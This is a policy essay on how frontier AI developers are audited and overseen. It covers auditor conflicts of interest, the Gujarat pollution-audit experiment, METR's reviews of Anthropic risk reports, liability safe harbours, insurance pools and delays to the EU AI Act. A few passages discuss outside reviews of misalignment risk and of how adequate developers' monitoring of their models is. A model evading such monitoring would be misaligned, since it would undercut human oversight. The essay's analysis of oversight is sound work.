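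The Act's two sentences on auditor independence bar either party from having a financial interest in the other and bar the developer from making the fee depend on the results. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts. It also sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor. Cooley compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, where large online platforms also choose and pay their auditors. But a platform there cannot use a firm that has sold it related consulting in the past year, or one that has audited it for more than ten years in a row.

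The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can make it read them on the premises and restrict its note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no clear right to the full one.

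The state can fine a developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework, so an auditor that honestly reports a violation could give the attorney general evidence against its own client. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that overlooks a violation.

### Why auditors favour their clients

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 on each annual audit. As long as its reports are clean, it has a 90 per cent chance each year of being rehired for the next, so it can expect nine more audits. If it reports a serious failing this year, its chance of being rehired falls to 50 per cent, and it can expect only five. Reporting the failing therefore costs the firm the profit on four audits, or $2 million. Suppose also that a false report has a one in 50 chance of being exposed, and that exposure would cost the firm $20 million in other business. The expected cost of overlooking the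 failing is then $400,000, so the firm overlooks it, even without a bribe or threat.

The result changes if the chance of exposure rises above 10 per cent, because a false report then costs the audit firm more than it saves. It also changes if somebody other than the developer assigns the audits. An honest report then costs the firm nothing, so even a 2 per cent chance of exposure is enough to keep it honest.

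A developer can also get a favourable report from an honest auditor. If five honest auditors each have a 40 per cent chance of judging a borderline company compliant, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is 92 per cent. The developer only needs to find one who would, and it can learn a lot about how lenient an auditor is from past reports or a conversation before signing the contract. Over time, strict auditors lose work to lenient ones and leave the business.

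Even auditors with nothing to gain tend to side with the client. In a 2002 article, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described a study in which 139 professional auditors judged a company's ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined that another firm doing business with it had hired them. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

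Probably fewer than a dozen companies will fall under the Illinois rule at first, so a specialist AI auditor might depend on two or three of them for most of its income. This weakens the usual argument that auditors will not risk their reputation for one client because their business depends on it. That argument has some force for an accounting firm with thousands of clients.

### The experiment in Gujarat

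The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As in Illinois, the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system while the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

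- a random draw decided which auditor went to which plant;
- auditors received a flat fee from a central pool of money instead of a payment from the plant;
- independent teams returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Their readings clustered just below the limit.

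Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, understates this by saying that audits are 80 per cent more likely to mislead when the plant pays. A fall of 80 per cent means that auditors under the old system were five times as likely to give a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported truthfully under the new one while still giving false passes under the old, so the system mattered more than the auditors' characters.

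Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread among plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less without the threat of a serious penalty.

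Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the system contributed. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together, and the flat fee was higher than many plants had been paying, so auditors could afford to do the work properly. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but comparing the two years gives only suggestive evidence of its effect, because by then auditors had also learned that the repeat measurements were really being taken. A legislature that copied only the central payment could not count on an 80 per cent improvement.

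### Smoke readings and judgements about AI

Parts of an Illinois audit are like measuring particulates in a chimney, where the law sets a limit in milligrams and a second team can show that the first reading was wrong. Anyone with access can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, published a report on time or gave the state the same figures it had internally. But whether a company has "substantially complied" with a promise to manage its risks is a matter of judgement, and two honest experts may disagree.

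This weakens the remedy more than the diagnosis. Assigning auditors at random works as well for judgements as for measurements, because it only stops the developer from choosing its auditor. Repeat audits would still catch invented facts and careless work. But the bonus would work badly for judgements, because auditors who earned more by agreeing with a second opinion would try to guess that opinion, and an auditor who had noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

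Credit ratings are closer to AI audits because they are judgements about the future, and an early draft of the Gujarat study named them as an example of the same conflict. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged the issuers. In another 2012 study, John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined securities that banks had assembled from other debts before the financial crisis. They found that a leading agency often departed from its own statistical model when rating these securities, mostly in ways that increased the share given the top grade. An assessor seems to have more scope to favour the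 client when the assessment depends more on judgement.

### An evaluator that takes no fee

A company that pays no fee can still control an evaluator's access, as with the nonprofit METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it carried out between August and October, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

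In May, METR (2026) published a review criticizing Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. It objected that the company relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

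On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were harsher in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

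Another of METR's reviews may have been less welcome to Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Yet in all three reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. METR may have been right each time, and agreement alone is not evidence of capture. But readers cannot check, because Anthropic decides how much of the evidence they see.

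The terms have improved. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, partly to meet its audit promise in the White House accord. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. It can still redact their work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason in a race, though it would also be a convenient one for a company with something to hide. METR had at least kept the right to tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

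The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The complaint about staffing is also fair, since the autumn assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. But Gyges wrote before the October and November reviews, which a company that wanted only praise would not have allowed to be published.

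METR depends on companies for access much as a commercial auditor depends on them for fees, and this creates a similar problem. If a review angered Anthropic, METR could lose its data and much of its influence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but participation was voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could have declined. SB 315 solves this part of the problem by requiring developers in Illinois to have an auditor, though they can replace it, and by giving the auditor a legal right to the material it needs.

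Anthropic's standard of independence is stricter than the Act's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A specialist that earned half its income from one developer would fail that test but could probably satisfy the Illinois law. The standard is also hard to meet. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a business group that helps companies adopt Anthropic's models.

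### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees to tell it where to look. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no details.

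The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

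Outsiders cannot tell who is right, since dismissed employees have reason to say they were dismissed over a matter of principle and a company under investigation has reason to cite security. A developer needs rules about secrets, and those rules still apply when an evaluator visits. But because OpenAI has not explained what the three employees did wrong, cautious employees who remain will probably tell the next evaluator less, even if the company acted fairly.

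SB 315 would not clearly protect an employee in Korbak's position. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list auditors among those recipients.

### Changes to the Illinois design

The evidence best supports taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Illinois could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company at random and pay the auditors from a common fund. SB 315 already makes large developers share the emergency management agency's costs of running the Act, so legislators could raise that fee to fund the audits. They should also add repeat audits, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee has no reason to please the developer but also little reason to work hard.

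The extra cost would be small. Suppose six developers fall under the Act and a thorough audit costs $3 million. Under the present law, they would already spend $18 million on audits. Repeating two of the six audits each year would add $6 million, and staff to run the system might cost $2 million. Split equally, the extra $8 million comes to about $1.3 million per company, or 0.27 per cent of revenue for one that takes in $500 million and 0.013 per cent for one that takes in $10 billion. The fine would also have to rise, since on these figures a developer that refused its first audit would save $3 million and risk a penalty of only $1 million.

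Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer competently, so the draw might be among three or four, and an auditor could go from one company straight to its competitor. A place on the list would be worth millions, so auditors and developers would both lobby the agency over who got one. TechNet's complaint that auditors must make subjective judgements is stronger if a company cannot pick an auditor whose judgement it respects. Giving the company a right to publish a reply alongside the audit would partly address that complaint.

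Some changes would have much smaller drawbacks. The attorney general could receive the full report, which would end the developer's control over what the state knows without contradicting Anthropic's argument about helping competitors. The report might leak, though the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests. Legislators could also add auditors to the list of people safety staff may speak to. The OpenAI case supports this only weakly because the facts are in dispute, but the company would lose little, since auditors must already keep information confidential if the developer requires it. A ban on auditors selling other services to the developers they audit is more doubtful while qualified auditors are so scarce.

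Companies that want a single national rule would resist any stricter version. A federal law can stand in for SB 315 only if its audits are as strict, so a higher standard in Illinois would be harder for Congress to match. A similar proposal failed in finance. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but negotiators on the final bill replaced it with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board. Gujarat's regulator did adopt random assignment in 2015, after learning from the experiment how many of the reports it relied on were false.

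## Liability protection in exchange for private oversight

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. A legislature could instead offer them something in return for accepting oversight, most obviously protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes such a safe harbour. A developer that submitted to a licensed private overseer would be immune from tort claims (suits over injury or lost property) when customers misuse its models.

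### Ball's case against a single regulator

Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Each body writes its own safety standards and audits the developers that choose to join it once a year. A developer loses its liability protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its overseer withdraws its certificate. It also stays liable for what its models do while it is using them itself, so the protection would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

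Ball reached this plan partly through public choice theory. He accepts that developers may capture a regulator, but he worries as much about other interest groups. AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, which are among the best-organised interests in America. A single regulator would give these groups one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its output. Ball wants legislatures to settle those conflicts openly. He also asks why people who distrust monopolies accept one in regulation, and points out that Congress has underfunded the office that enforces chip export controls, although both parties support its work.

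The argument about the professions is much stronger against a regulator of all AI than against one whose statute covers only catastrophic risks. An agency that assesses whether a model can help make a pathogen has no obvious power to protect lawyers from competition. Ball's licensing commission would attract the same lobbyists, which is why he would deny it broad rulemaking power.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes making private oversight compulsory. Under this scheme, which Hadfield and Clark first published in 2019, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every company in the field must hire one. For example, a frontier developer would have to hire a licensed firm to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the prospect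 of profit would attract engineers and investors to develop better tests.

The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act resemble this version more than Ball's. A compulsory market needs no safe harbour to attract members, but legislators must pass it over the objections of firms that would rather not pay. Ball's version is easier to pass because unwilling firms can ignore it, so its success depends on whether developers want protection from lawsuits enough to pay for it.

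### What liability achieves, and where it stops

Liability gives a firm a reason to count harm to other people. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 to 2 per cent, saving others $20 million on average. The firm has a reason to buy it only if it would have to compensate the victims. Officials do not need to foresee the accident or know that the precaution exists, because liability gives the firm a reason to ask its own engineers, who do know.

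In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell found that liability works better than regulation where firms know more about their risks than officials do, and that regulation works better where firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

Ball thinks liability is a poor way to handle misuse of AI. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines. Almost any misuse of AI is foreseeable, because intelligence is involved in everything people do. Victims also tend to sue whoever is richest. The Chinese agent Manus ran partly on an Anthropic model, and Ball expects that anyone it harmed would have found Anthropic the easiest target. Only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims.

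These costs are real, but the telephone comparison is weak. A telephone company can't detect fraud without listening to its customers' calls, whereas AI developers already monitor how people use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. If developers can prevent some kinds of misuse more cheaply than anyone else, they need a reason to do it. Ball agrees that they should bear at least some of the cost.

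Liability gives a firm a much weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the firm cannot pay more than it has. The table shows a 0.1 per cent chance of accidents of various sizes for a firm with $50 billion to lose.

| Harm | Expected loss to others | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |
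| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million |

The firm would refuse to spend $200 million to eliminate the $1 trillion risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. Leading developers are now worth far more than $50 billion, but most of that value is expected future profit, and a catastrophe would probably destroy much of it before any victim could collect.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested charging firms extra for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. In the $1 trillion case, victims would go uncompensated for $950 billion of harm, an expected loss of $950 million. If a related minor accident had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the court would have to add $19 billion to the damages to make the firm account for that loss. If the minor accident did $100 million of harm, the addition would be 190 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has indicated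 that punitive awards above nine times compensation will seldom be constitutional, so judges would probably reduce the award.

### When a firm would opt in

A developer gains by joining Ball's scheme if the protection is worth more to it than the oversight costs. Suppose oversight costs $15 million a year. A complete safe harbour removes all the developer's expected payments for misuse. Under a weaker version, the rebuttable presumption, courts assume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff shows otherwise. Suppose this removes a quarter of the expected payments.

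| Expected payments for misuse each year | Gain from joining, with complete protection | Gain from joining, with a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$5 million | −$12.5 million |
| $40 million | $25 million | −$5 million |
| $100 million | $85 million | $10 million |

The weaker the underlying liability, the less oversight firms will accept in exchange for a safe harbour. Ball concedes that some firms might stay out of the scheme if they got only a presumption.

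Developers' liability may well be weak at present. The victim of a crime committed with AI would have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, and courts often treat the criminal's own act as breaking the causal link. But even a company that expects to win may pay to avoid an unpredictable jury or years of handing over internal documents. Ball also thinks certification would help developers sell to banks and other regulated customers. But if those sales were enough to make developers join, the public would gain nothing by giving up its right to sue.

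The safe harbour also weakens the incentive for safety, since a protected developer has less reason to take precautions its overseer has not asked for. Ball suggests a variation in which full protection applies only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in damage. This would be a clear improvement, because a developer with $50 billion can pay for accidents well above that threshold, so liability would still encourage caution in the range where it works best. The overseer would have to supply most of the pressure to prevent still larger accidents, for which liability works badly.

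### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

State Senator Jerry McNerney's California bill, SB 813, originally gave developers even more protection than Ball wanted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes near-total immunity for injuries and property damage caused by any certified AI model or application, except in cases of intentional misconduct. A company that noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving cars and put them on the road anyway would have been immune from a lawsuit by the family of a pedestrian they killed. It would also have had a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them could expose it to accusations of intending harm.

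Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. It told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations qualified to certify AI. Clark also has an interest in the subject because he co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy oversight under his and Hadfield's plan. Fathom's and Clark's interests don't refute the proposals.

Lawyers for injured consumers opposed SB 813. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, whose members the immunity was supposed to attract. The two groups complained about vague terms such as "heightened care" and about the industry's exclusion from the certifying bodies. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. By January 2026 the presumption had also been removed, and TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the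 Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

The Assembly passed what remained of SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. As in Illinois, the company being assessed may pay the verifier, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

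Every organised group kept what it cared about most. The lawyers can still sue, developers can decline to take part, and would-be verifiers can seek a state designation that should help them find customers. The public gets a list of approved auditors, which may be useful if California requires audits.

The trade groups' resistance in 2025 suggests that liability was too weak for the offer to be worth much. If their members had feared lawsuits over AI, the groups should have fought to keep an immunity that covered almost everything. However, they may have hoped for better terms, and many of their members do not build models. In July 2026, after the safe harbour had been removed, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

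### Liability first, protection afterwards

Advocates who want developers to accept private oversight should therefore strengthen liability before they offer protection from it. Vaccines provide a precedent. Lawsuits in the 1980s drove manufacturers out of the market and made insurance hard to get. In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose, and gave manufacturers substantial protection in return. Ball reports an estimate that about 85 per cent of the programme's money reaches victims. Manufacturers had a strong reason to accept this bargain because they were already losing in court.

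The new liability would make Ball's safe harbour more attractive only if it covered the same harms. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act would not do this alone, because it concerns models that act in ways nobody intended, whereas Ball offers protection against claims over misuse by customers.

Advocates also have to prevent Congress from granting the protection without requiring oversight. The White House framework would bar states from penalizing developers when others misuse their models. If Congress enacted that ban and extended it to private lawsuits, developers would automatically get much of the protection Ball wants them to earn, and few would then pay for an overseer. Supporters of private oversight and the trial lawyers who opposed SB 813 therefore share an interest in preventing such a law.

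A bill that only increased liability would probably meet the same resistance from developers as SB 1047 did. Protecting developers who accept private oversight from that liability, in the same statute, would soften the resistance. But once developers had the protection, they could lobby to relax the oversight while keeping the protection. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the protection expire after a few years, so that developers would have to ask for its renewal.

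### What insurers would enforce

Insurers could provide some of the oversight, because they have to pay claims when a client causes harm, while an auditor that misses a danger usually keeps its fee. If an inspection costs an insurer $500,000 and leads to changes that reduce expected claims by $3 million, the insurer is $2.5 million better off until competition forces it to lower its premiums. Since 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company has sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insures.

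Monitoring is often not the cheapest way for an insurer to protect itself. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in a 2022 article that insurers frequently do little to make their clients safer. Insurers can instead raise the premium, limit the policy or refuse the risk, and competitors may copy any safety research that an insurer pays for.

Insurers have so far excluded some AI risks and covered others. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The amounts covered are small compared with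 the losses from a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

Insurers particularly fear that a fault in one widely used model will produce thousands of claims at once. They can survive a single large loss, but not one from every client at the same time. And when an insurer does write a policy, it ignores any harm above the policy's limit. With a limit of $500 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe costs the insurer $500,000 on average, whether the damage is $500 million or $1 trillion, so it won't spend more than $500,000 to remove the risk.

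### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s American insurers would not cover a serious reactor accident in full, and manufacturers told Congress that they would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much private insurance as was available, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody had to pay for damage beyond the combined $560 million.

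Congress later replaced most of the government's share with the industry's money. Each site's operator now carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

This arrangement gives every operator a financial stake in the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry created an institute that sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants, and a mutual insurer considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with large improvements in safety and called the operators "hostages of each other". But federal inspectors also monitored the plants, and the institute could threaten to report a stubborn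 company to them, so enforcement never depended on insurance alone.

The cap is the weak part of the Act because, under it, an American operator has no financial reason to consider harm above $16 billion. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has come to several times that amount. Congress intended the Act to last ten years while insurers gained experience, but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act to 2065. Olson would have expected the cap to last, because a few companies value it greatly and hardly any voters have heard of it.

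A similar pool for AI would have far fewer contributors, so five developers paying $160 million each would raise only $800 million. To raise $100 billion, each would have to risk $20 billion, which would make them watch one another. Electricity companies could share safety lessons because most had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. AI developers would be opening their laboratories to rivals, and the pool's members could use its safety rules to keep newcomers out. Congress could still require each developer to carry as much insurance as the market would sell. It should be much slower to grant a liability cap, because the nuclear cap has been so hard to remove.

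### Competition on leniency

The main objection to private regulators is that they will compete by being lenient, because they depend on fees from the companies they assess, as pollution auditors in Gujarat once did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection against SB 813, whose original version punished a bad certifier only by removing its designation.

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its liability protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid bodies with lax standards.

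The threat of revocation may be too weak. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing a year's protection would cost it $40 million. The developer will choose the lenient body unless the chance of revocation is above 25 per cent a year. The threat also becomes less credible as the body grows, because revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. The conviction of Arthur Andersen in 2002 completed the firm's collapse and left only four large ones, and in 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. Ball's commission could avoid the problem by limiting each body's share of the market, but with only about five frontier developers, a body with two clients would already cover 40 per cent of them.

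Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each would have to achieve the government's chosen outcomes to keep its licence. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheated, and officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. This is convincing for self-driving cars, where officials will soon see from the figures if a regulator's clients have too many accidents. It works badly for catastrophes, because a regulator that tolerated a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge the regulators' methods, so the quality of oversight would depend on that group's skill and independence.

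How the government pays private regulators also affects how well they oversee developers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled regulators that choose whether to invest in good detection, and developers that see this choice before deciding how safe to be. In the model, paying a bounty for each violation caught fails because developers behave well when they face a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing, and developers go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that missed a violation they should have found.

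Their remedy works only if someone discovers the violations that private regulators miss. If good detection costs a regulator 1 for each developer and the government pays 3, a careful regulator earns 2. A careless one keeps the full 3 unless the government finds out what it overlooked, so the government has to uncover more than a third of the overlooked violations to make carelessness less profitable. Hadfield and Clark draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. Private regulators can take over much of the technical work, but legislators still have to fund officials who can check it.

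## The European Union's AI Act after it was passed

None of the American laws on frontier AI has been in force long enough to show whether later governments will keep it. The European Union's AI Act is older, having entered into force on 1 August 2024. Many of its duties were to start two or three years later, which gave companies time to lobby against them. The duties on developers of general-purpose models started on schedule. Most of the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them until December 2027.

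### The timetable of 2024 and the dates now in force

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, separately from specific uses of AI. Developers must document these models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The rules for high-risk uses cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

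The table compares the original dates with those now in force under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

| Duty | Start date set in 2024 | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
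| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The duties still apply to Meta because they come from the Act, and developers that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply. By contrast, a company can drop a purely voluntary pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

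In an open letter of 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties. A European Commission spokesman ruled it out the next day. On 19 November, however, the Commission proposed a pause for only the high-risk duties in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI.

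Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready. EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes* gives the latest possible dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the national governments made these the fixed start dates. They had expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over which regulated products the Act should cover delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

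For some products the delay will become a lasting exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design, unless public authorities use the system. The amended Act makes clear that the maker can keep selling new units in the meantime. If companies launch 1,000 high-risk designs a year, a 16-month delay exempts about 1,300 more. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly. But a company now has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to put off improvements afterwards.

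### Why a law can weaken after it passes

A legislature cannot bind its successors, and the members who voted for a law may have left or changed their minds by the time it needs defending. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to American reforms after they pass. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public without strong backing from interest groups. The public follows a bill's passage and then loses interest, but the firms that lost have as much money at stake as before, so they keep lobbying.

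The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks for a few to lower rates for many. Hardly anyone gained enough from a simpler tax code to defend it, and by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes, according to *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of Patashnik's book. Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept new competitors out, so no agency remained to run the old system. The surviving airlines had rebuilt their businesses for competition, and few could have gone back to the old system.

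Patashnik therefore thinks that reforms last when they change who has an interest in the policy. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) explains how a law with diffuse benefits can do this. The law may create work for companies that then want to keep the law in place, or lead regulated firms to make changes that would be expensive to reverse. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and R. Kent Weaver, 2020) advises analysts to ask both whether a policy can pass and whether it will build its own supporters.

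Repeal is fairly rare. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research which found that an American spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so roughly nine in ten survive the decade. Postponing a safety law is easier for politicians than repealing it, because they can say they want it to work properly and don't have to argue that people do not need the protection.

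Suppose a law costs a group of firms €300 million a year. If they discount future savings at 10 per cent, repeal is worth €3 billion to them and a 16-month delay is worth about €375 million. Suppose also that repeal would cost the minister 100,000 votes and delay only 2,000. The firms then save €30,000 per vote lost through repeal, but almost €190,000 per vote lost through delay. They should ask for a delay first, and they can ask for another later.

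Repeated delays can end in repeal. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to have an auditor check their internal financial controls. Large companies began doing so in 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission kept postponing the requirement for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them. The large companies, which had already paid to set up their controls, still have to comply.

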